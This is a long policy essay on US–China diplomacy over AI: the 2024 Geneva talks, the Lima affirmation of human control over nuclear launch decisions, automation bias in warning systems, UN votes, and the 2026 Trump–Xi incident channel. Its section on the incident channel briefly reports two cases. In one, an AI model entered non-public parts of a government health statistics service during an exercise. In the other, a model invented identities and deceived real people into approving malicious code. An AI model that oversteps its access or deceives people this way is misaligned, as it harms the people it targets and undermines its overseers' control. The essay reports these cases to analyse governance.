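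In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also blames the choice of delegates. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. This explains the tone of the meeting better than its outcome. The Chinese delegation did include the ministries and the regulator responsible for AI, and more engineers could not have changed a chip policy that the White House refused to negotiate. Singer says that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal, which would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The deal would have been hard to enforce, because Washington could count the chips it released but could not easily check how Chinese laboratories tested their models.

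The two sides may have agreed more about nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that both stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. That does not contradict the attendees' complaints, which were about AI escaping human control in general. But Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes the whole meeting as focused on military uses of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the delegation lists, or with an American official's statement beforehand that the talks would cover the full range of risks.

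### The two readouts

The White House published its account the next day. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America posted its own on WeChat. The newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced the Chinese text with a translation, and China's State Council published an official English version.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
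| What the sides discussed | Their approaches to AI safety and risk | AI risks, global governance and other concerns |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the UN as the main channel |
| Views credited to both sides | None | AI brings opportunities and risks; both will carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |
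| Further contact | The United States wants open lines of communication | China is willing to communicate more with other countries, including the United States |

Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons, military AI or a date for another meeting.

The White House did not explain what misuse it meant. China's complaint was probably about the chip controls, which it had been protesting for a year and a half. China's official English version used the harsher word "repression", where the foreign reporters Keaten and Chan wrote "restrictions and pressure".

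Only the Chinese government reported any agreement, and it was on a point almost anyone would accept, that AI brings both opportunities and risks. The White House reported no shared view, and described even the wish to keep talking as an American one.

### The two UN resolutions

China preferred the UN as the main channel, and it had supported an American text there two months before Geneva. On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China, according to the South China Morning Post. The White House also used the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its account of Geneva, so China had already formally joined the global consensus described in that account.

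The United States in turn backed a Chinese resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. It was one of more than 140 countries that co-sponsored the text. The resolution called on richer countries to help developing ones build their own ability to use AI. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that China could use against the chip controls.

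Neither resolution is binding, and both deal with civilian AI, so each government could join without giving up any chips, weapons or research programmes. Refusing would also have looked petty when so many other countries had signed on. The two governments supported each other's general principles in the same months that their officials were arguing in private, but that doesn't show that either would accept a limit it disliked.

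### Why there was no second meeting

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, and nobody had expected one. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reported a month later that the talks had led to no concrete decisions either, although both governments said they were satisfied to have had the chance to talk. American officials had described the meeting as groundwork and said its results would influence future rounds, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. No further round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

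It is unclear how seriously either side pursued a second round. Sullivan mentions neither an American proposal for one nor a Chinese refusal in his interview with the Los Angeles Times or in his essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). His comments do suggest some reasons why there was no second round. He believed that Xi and Wang were convinced of the need for talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time. Biden's government had little time, because the presidential election was less than six months away when the delegations met, and a Chinese official could reasonably wait to see who would be enforcing the chip controls in 2025.

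The Americans were also negotiating separately over nuclear weapons, and those talks succeeded in November 2024. After the election, Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, but he recalls that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks* describes the Biden-era channel as faltering after a single meeting.

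### Failure or first exchange

Singer judges that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress", and the four attendees' account supports him. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a broader criticism, which holds that China's behaviour at the talks fits its long refusal to accept serious arms control. On this view, Beijing would resist any agreement that limited its AI capabilities because some Chinese military strategists think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions in arms control negotiations.

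A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, called it an important precedent and suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later talks. RSIS also warned that disputes over other issues could derail those talks. Sullivan concedes in his essay that the Geneva meeting had no significant results, but he thinks holding it mattered. He says the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work, though he does not list them. He helped design the policy, so he has reason to defend it.

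The Geneva talks are best judged by whether they contributed to the nuclear affirmation six months later. The idea for the affirmation did not originate there. Sullivan writes that the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so those negotiations must have started before Woodside, at least six months before the Geneva talks. The State Department was also already pressing China on the subject. The White House implied that Geneva did contribute, since its readout of the Lima meeting presented what the presidents said about AI as building on the dialogue and on their support for each other's UN resolutions. The talks gave officials another chance to discuss the idea, and they may have helped persuade the Chinese that Washington was serious.

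The Geneva talks also did not bring the two governments closer on the risks that the Americans had most wanted to discuss. By 2026 Singer thought China was taking extreme risks more seriously, but he based this on China's own investment in safety research, such as the tests that Shanghai AI Lab had developed, not on anything its diplomats had learned in Geneva. The nuclear affirmation does not refute the Council's criticism either, because it did not require China to give up any capability it was known to want.

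The meeting probably did more to inform the two governments than to bring them together. Jeannette Chu, a former diplomat, has said that talks of this kind show Washington where China is heading with AI and where it is vulnerable, according to The Next Web. In Geneva the Americans learned that Chinese officials would put chips ahead of safety, and the Chinese learned that Washington would not bargain over its chip controls. Neither government changed its position as a result. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that loosening the controls was still one of Xi's main requests when the two governments opened a new AI dialogue in September 2026.

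## The November 2024 affirmation of human control over nuclear use

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the American election. They talked for about 90 minutes during the APEC summit, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Most of what the two governments published afterwards repeated old positions. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found that the American readout largely followed the one from Woodside a year earlier, with the notable addition that the presidents had agreed people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

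### One sentence in three documents

The White House readout and the English versions of the two accounts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs all contain the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The table compares the verb before that phrase in each text and the other points on AI.

| Point | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
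|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| Prudent development of military AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dealing with the risks of AI and making it safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The overview by the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs therefore matches the American text on every point. The change of verb matters little, because a government that stresses a need also accepts that the need exists.

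The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, but the sentences around it do, and the press took it to be about AI, as in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Read literally, though, the sentence covers any device that could launch a weapon without a person, including a simple one that follows fixed rules. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system could detect signs of a nuclear strike and, if contact with Moscow had failed, pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. Historians still disagree about how automatic it was.

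Neither government defined "human control" or "decision". They did not create a way to check the promise or schedule a meeting to develop it.

### How the two governments reached it

The United States had made a broader promise on its own in October 2022, when the Pentagon wrote in its Nuclear Posture Review that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain had promised in June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, using nearly the same wording as the Pentagon's later review.

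The United States then tried to persuade other governments to promise human control over nuclear use. In February 2023 the State Department published a political declaration on military AI that included this promise, but the version that other governments joined that November left it out. China joined neither version. In May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, State Department official Paul Dean told reporters that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

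Alongside this diplomacy, Brookings and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran unofficial talks on AI and national security from 2019, which brought together former officials, retired officers and researchers. The retired general John Allen led the American side, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. In 2020 they published paired essays on limits for military AI. Participants without government posts could try out proposals without committing their governments to them. They could also explain to each other what a phrase like "human in the loop" meant in practice. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Lima wording came from these meetings, but Chinese officials had heard the idea from their own specialists well before Biden raised it.

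China had several reasons to hold back. Its officials argued that the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals, should reduce them before asking anything of China. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in mid-2024. The American stockpile held about 3,700. Beijing also preferred to discuss when a country may use nuclear weapons. It has promised since 1964 never to use them first, and in July 2024 it proposed that the other nuclear powers negotiate a treaty making the same commitment, but the proposal went unanswered. The United States, which wanted a statement on human control, has always declined to promise no first use.

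Officials from the two countries had met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first arms control consultations since the Obama administration. They never held a second round. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. China had similarly halted climate talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Washington had been unwilling to disown that visit, and it was also unwilling to give up the arms sales.

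In September 2024, China also declined to endorse the document that about 60 countries accepted at a summit on military AI in Seoul. It had endorsed the equivalent document at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but the Seoul document added a passage on nuclear weapons, in much the same broad terms as the 2022 paper by the three Western powers. A reporter asked Sullivan in Lima how China's position had changed in two months. He declined to explain Beijing's thinking and said only, according to the White House transcript, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

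The wording may help explain why Xi accepted the Lima statement when China had not endorsed the Seoul document. The Seoul document called for human control over the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so Xi could accept it without opening any part of China's command system to discussion. He also made the promise to another president instead of joining a text that America's allies had drafted. The timing helped too, because Biden wanted a result before he left office, and Xi wanted to show the next administration that the relationship could still produce one.

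The suspension of arms control talks did not prevent the two countries from agreeing on a statement about human control over nuclear use. Sullivan had visited Beijing in late August 2024 and met both Wang Yi and Xi. Officials close to the two presidents could still negotiate a single sentence after China's foreign ministry had closed the regular channel, but they could not negotiate over missiles, warheads or data exchanges, which need specialists who meet repeatedly.

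### From sensor to launch

A leader's choice is one step in a longer process. The American system is the best documented, and it works roughly as follows.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Ground radars can detect the missile once it rises above their horizon, which may be ten minutes or more later. Officers at warning centres then judge whether the signals show an attack, how large it is and where it is heading. The United States looks for agreement between two different kinds of sensor, so that one fault cannot produce a convincing alarm. Military advisers brief the president on the warning and the available strike plans. The president alone decides whether to launch, and proves his identity with a code when giving the order. Military staff turn the order into a short coded message. Crews in silos, submarines and aircraft check that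 the message is genuine before launching.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than fifteen minutes. After detection and briefing, the US president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. The pressure to decide quickly is greatest for a country that plans to launch its own missiles before the enemy's land. China long avoided this pressure by keeping most warheads apart from their missiles and planning to retaliate after an attack. The Pentagon's recent reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards what China calls "early warning counterstrike", with new satellites, radars and silos, which would leave Xi with as little time to decide.

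The next table sets the two promises against these steps.

| Step | What happens | Lima sentence, 2024 | US policy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars detect a possible launch | Not covered | Covered where critical |
| Warning | Officers judge whether it is an attack | Not covered | Covered where critical |
| Options | Advisers present possible responses | Not covered | Covered where critical |
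| **Decision** | **The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons** | **Covered** | **Covered** |
| Order | Staff confirm the leader's identity and send the order | Not covered | Covered where critical |
| Launch | Crews verify the order and fire | Not covered | Covered where critical |

The 2022 US policy is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as a decision to stop using them. But it applies only to actions that are "critical", and the Pentagon decides which actions are. It also permits AI at every step as long as a person remains involved.

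The negotiators knew the longer American formula and did not use it, which weighs against reading "the decision" in the Lima sentence as including its preparation. That reading is still possible, since decisions require information.

Governments are most likely to use AI in the steps that the Lima statement leaves out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that the United States will introduce it first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. About two weeks before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, said that AI would improve his command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that intelligence systems outside the nuclear system, such as the image recognition software in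 the Pentagon's Project Maven, also supply information to leaders and may give them false confidence in it.

Nobody is proposing to keep AI out of nuclear operations altogether. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible benefits in maintenance and planning, and better detection could reduce false alarms. It also puts meaningful human control first among five principles for using AI in this field. A false alarm is the simplest illustration of why "meaningful" is hard to define.

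### A false alarm with a person in charge

In an example with invented numbers, warning software detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 100,000 nights without an attack. The chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary night is one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to any warning of a very rare event.

If warning software ran for 100 million nights, with real attacks on 100 of them, it would detect 99 of the attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 99 in 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real. If the designers displayed the detection rate as a confidence score, a leader would see "99 per cent" beside a warning that was probably false.

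An alarm is much more likely to be real if war already seems likely. Suppose a crisis over Taiwan has raised the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 on any night. The same software, with the same error rates, now produces alarms that are real about 99 per cent of the time. How much weight to give a warning therefore depends on a political judgement about the other country's intentions, which satellites cannot provide. Either a person has to make that judgement at the time, or a programmer has to build one into the software beforehand.

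A second sensor helps a great deal. Suppose ground radars would detect nine in ten real attacks and give a false signal on one quiet night in 100. If the satellites raise an alarm on an ordinary night and the radars show nothing, the chance of a real attack drops from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent. But waiting for the radars uses up much of the time the leader has.

Now suppose the software merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single score, which hides the fact that the radars have detected nothing. It also ranks the possible responses, and the first is to launch before the silos are hit. The leader has six minutes to decide. He asks a general for advice, but the general is looking at the same screen, and the leader approves the first option.

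A person made the decision, so the country has kept the Lima promise. The leader had formal control, meaning the authority to choose, but he lacked effective control, which also requires evidence he can question, time to question it and a realistic chance of refusing. The steps that reduced his control all came earlier, and the Lima sentence does not cover them.

### How people respond to automated advice

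Psychologists call excessive trust in such advice automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

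Training did not solve the problem. In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots shut the engine down, though the other instruments showed no fire, and about two thirds later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. A general who has just seen a high score for an incoming attack might similarly misremember the radar picture.

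The bias has also led to deaths. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery identified a returning British Tornado aircraft as a hostile missile. The battery's crew had very little time and fired, killing both airmen.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task that involved identifying aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A president who has heard of earlier false alarms may be much more sceptical than a student in a laboratory. Nobody has run such a test on a head of government, and an experiment cannot reproduce the stakes of a real nuclear decision.

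The nuclear setting may still be worse than aviation, because a warning system has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, while an airline can learn from thousands of real flights. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that a model may therefore do well in simulations and fail in a crisis, and that an enemy might corrupt its training data. It adds that a model's advice can look more objective than a person's, which encourages operators under pressure to rely on it. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) notes that mistrust between China and the United States is already high and that AI could shorten the time available for decisions.

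The best-known case of human judgement preventing a disaster shows that people need control over the information behind a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably deceived the satellites. Petrov was informing a decision about nuclear use, not making it, so the Lima sentence would not have protected his role. The American wording of 2022 would have, if the Soviet Union had adopted it, because it also covers informing a decision.

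Even that wording only puts a person in the process. If Petrov had trusted the satellites as the pilots trusted the fire message, he would have passed the alarm to his superiors, and a human would still have been "in the loop". Effective control depends on arrangements that neither text specifies, such as sensors that fail independently, displays that show when the sensors disagree, and officers who practise rejecting warnings.

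### Empty promise or useful first

The case against the Lima sentence is that neither government had to concede anything. No leader wants to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in China the Communist Party guards its control of the armed forces especially closely. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of the weapons. The promise is also impossible to check, because inspectors can count missile silos but cannot prove that a government has no hidden launch program.

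In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in the online journal War on the Rocks that the United States consider an AI system able to order retaliation, because new missiles left the president too little time to respond. The idea appeals most to a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system for that reason, and China, with a smaller arsenal than the United States, has more reason to fear such a strike. The United States therefore gained something from hearing Xi rule the idea out, even if he had never considered it.

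Automatic retaliation also deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government would therefore gain no deterrence from building such a system secretly, and announcing the system would openly contradict its own promise. So a public statement removes much of the reason to build one, although nobody can verify compliance. This argument does not apply to a government that wants revenge after its own destruction and does not care about deterrence. It also does not apply to the subtler danger of software that shapes a human choice, since a government can adopt such software gradually and sincerely believe that people are still in control.

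Defenders also value the sentence as a starting point for further talks. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. Each government now knows that the other has publicly accepted the principle, and diplomats can start from it when they want to discuss warning systems. Sullivan described it as a basic principle to build on, and argued that the larger danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

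The United States therefore gained more from the affirmation, because China made a new public commitment while the United States promised less than it already required of itself. Outsiders cannot see whether China's conduct changed, but later events have so far given little support to the argument that the Lima statement was a first step. The arms control consultations did not restart before Biden left office, and no public agreement has extended the promise to the sensors, warnings and options that come before a decision to use nuclear weapons.

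### The vote at the United Nations

Other governments tried to extend the affirmation. Mexico drafted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other states to make similar declarations. It also demanded human control and oversight of whole command, control and communications systems, a far wider requirement than human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and asked nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure it. Like the Lima affirmation, the resolution is not binding.

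The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, France, Britain, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS reports that the three Western nuclear powers objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. China's reasons for abstaining were much like the others' reasons for voting against.

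Some governments without nuclear weapons had similar doubts. Japan abstained in the committee vote before the Assembly's because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt complained that Mexico had weakened its draft to win over the nuclear powers, which had then "elected to turn their back".

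These votes show that neither Washington nor Beijing wants the principle of human control extended, under other countries' supervision, to the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons. Both may still hold to the Lima promise, because a government can accept human control over that decision and still refuse to let the Assembly set rules for its satellites and radars. The voting record in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives some support for this reading. The Assembly voted separately on two paragraphs, one about the technical weaknesses of AI and one putting the subject on the agenda for 2026, but not on the paragraph that cited Lima.

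The American vote also had little to do with Trump, since France and Britain voted the same way and have kept their own promises of human control. His influence is clearer in the votes on a general resolution on military AI, which the United States supported in 2024 before voting against its successor in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. France, Britain and China were not among the five countries that voted no. The resolution passed, and governments met in Geneva in June 2026 for the first UN exchange devoted to military AI (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

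### Whether the promise outlasted Biden

In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not," and said the new administration would make its own choices.

American policy on human control rested on legislation as well as the Lima sentence. In December 2024 Congress wrote into its annual defence law that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Biden signed the law a month before he left office. The provision is only a statement of policy, but a president cannot cancel it alone, as he can a promise to Xi. China has had no change of leader, and in 2025 it abstained rather than vote against a resolution that cited China's own words.

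Trump's officials do not seem to have repeated the Lima sentence as a commitment to China, nor have they disowned it. In November 2025, the American delegate told the UN committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The delegate blamed Russia and China, and called China's nuclear build-up the largest since the end of the Cold War. The remark was about disarmament in general, but it shows that the administration placed little value on joint statements at the time.

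Bessent gave two descriptions of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen a year later. If the broader one, which AsiaOne reported, is accurate, the understanding includes nuclear decisions, and Trump may have renewed Biden's commitment without repeating its words.

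## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

The new Trump administration did not take up Sullivan's suggestion to continue the AI dialogue, which by May 2026 had not met since its only round, in Geneva two years earlier. Trump and Xi then discussed AI at all three of their meetings that year. What they agreed is much better documented for some meetings than for others.

### Beijing in May

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). He left without a joint statement, according to AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026). Bessent first announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed the plan on 19 May (Malay Mail, 2026).

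The two governments had agreed to hold talks but had not settled what the talks would cover. Guo's answer, which Xinhua published, gave no agenda, date or list of ministries. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader aim, comparing AI safety to checking the brakes before setting off.

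Guo's confirmation still matters because Beijing does not confirm everything Washington announces. The White House fact sheet on the same summit said both presidents wanted to keep Iran from having a nuclear weapon and to denuclearize North Korea. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

The timing was partly due to a new American model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of large American banks about it. A criminal gang with such a model could threaten Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

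The diplomatic calendar also encouraged a promise to talk. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, expected this to be the first of four meetings between the two men that year and thought Beijing wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls. Leaders who meet so often need things to announce, and a promise to talk was much easier than an agreement on American limits on AI chips. *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing yields modest results* (2026), from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute, reported that the two leaders settled nothing about those limits.

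Bessent took the lead because he already ran the trade negotiations with China, which were working. He and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier for economic policy, had prepared the trade truce that Trump and Xi approved in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's National Security Council had run the Geneva talks together with the State Department, but it lost much of its staff in 2025.

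The finance officials put in charge of AI also handled tariffs, farm sales and chips, which probably suited China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing had seen the AI dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while Washington had treated it as a specialist channel for managing risk. Bessent and He could in principle trade a concession on one subject for one on another, which the American delegates in Geneva could not do. But neither man has authority over his country's armed forces, though by November Bessent had announced a promise about military decisions.

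### New York and Washington in September

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) expected the talks to cover intellectual property and the risks of the most advanced models. It also reported that some Chinese commentators argued Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

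American worries about AI grew sharply just before the talks. A researcher resigned from Anthropic to protest what he saw as reckless risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also scaling back its development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

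Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings scaremongering meant to help the United States. Each government suspected that talk of AI's dangers was a trick to slow its own companies down, which makes it harder for the two to agree on a joint slowdown.

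Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the trade consultations and says in a single sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the officials also discussed sharing information about AI risks.

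Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September. A few hours before the talks, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), so he apparently thought existing law was enough. At the welcoming ceremony, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted Xi's remark as some openness to setting limits.

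The two presidents then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. China published its readout first, and the White House had still not published one by the next morning (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). According to the Chinese readout, Xi proposed that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump said that they should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation. This account made Trump sound much keener on cooperation than his own post had.

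The White House published the results in a fact sheet on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. The governments did not issue a joint statement, but the passages on AI are almost identical. According to both texts, the countries will hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, and they agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) repeated both points from Washington.

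One difference between the texts is timing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.

The two governments' accounts also differ on the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese text says "AI" throughout. When asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The reply was polite but did not adopt the term.

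The channel for "SI incidents" presumably covers today's models, since Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general and the Chinese text uses "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost every task. Under that definition, the channel might go unused until somebody built such a system.

The dialogue continued an effort that Biden's officials had started, but the incident channel was new. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that strong joint action was very difficult because both sides, though they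 wanted to avoid a catastrophe, also valued AI for global competition.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had told the UN General Assembly two days before the summit that the United States would reject any global mechanism for controlling AI. He accepted talks as a way to hear about AI's dangers but refused any rule that might hold back American companies.

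### The incident channel

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they must report or how the other side should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have clarified these points since.

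Two recent incidents show why the threshold is hard to set. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In another case, made public in August, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

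Neither incident would obviously count as a threat to national security, the test that the Americans proposed in New York. But if the people whom a model deceived had worked on software for a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would have seen false identities, harmful code and an American source, and could easily have concluded that an intelligence agency was responsible. A prompt call from Washington would be most useful in this kind of case, but a threshold based only on actual damage might not require one.

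Christopher LaRoche makes a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that, without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one such criterion in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

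A government is normally the first to learn of an accident with its own nuclear weapons, but AI incidents mostly happen inside private companies. US officials can pass on through the channel only what OpenAI, Anthropic or another company has reported, and a company may need weeks to understand what its model did. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, which Trump has been reluctant to add.

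Each government also has reasons to withhold alerts. An alert reveals what a model can do and where a laboratory's safeguards failed, and a rival could exploit both. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could slow even that.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. The Chinese and American defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

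### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected officials to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to a Reuters report in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had listed none of this work.

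Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the APEC summit. In Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no specific mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. At the summit, Trump argued against global regulation, which he said could stifle the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

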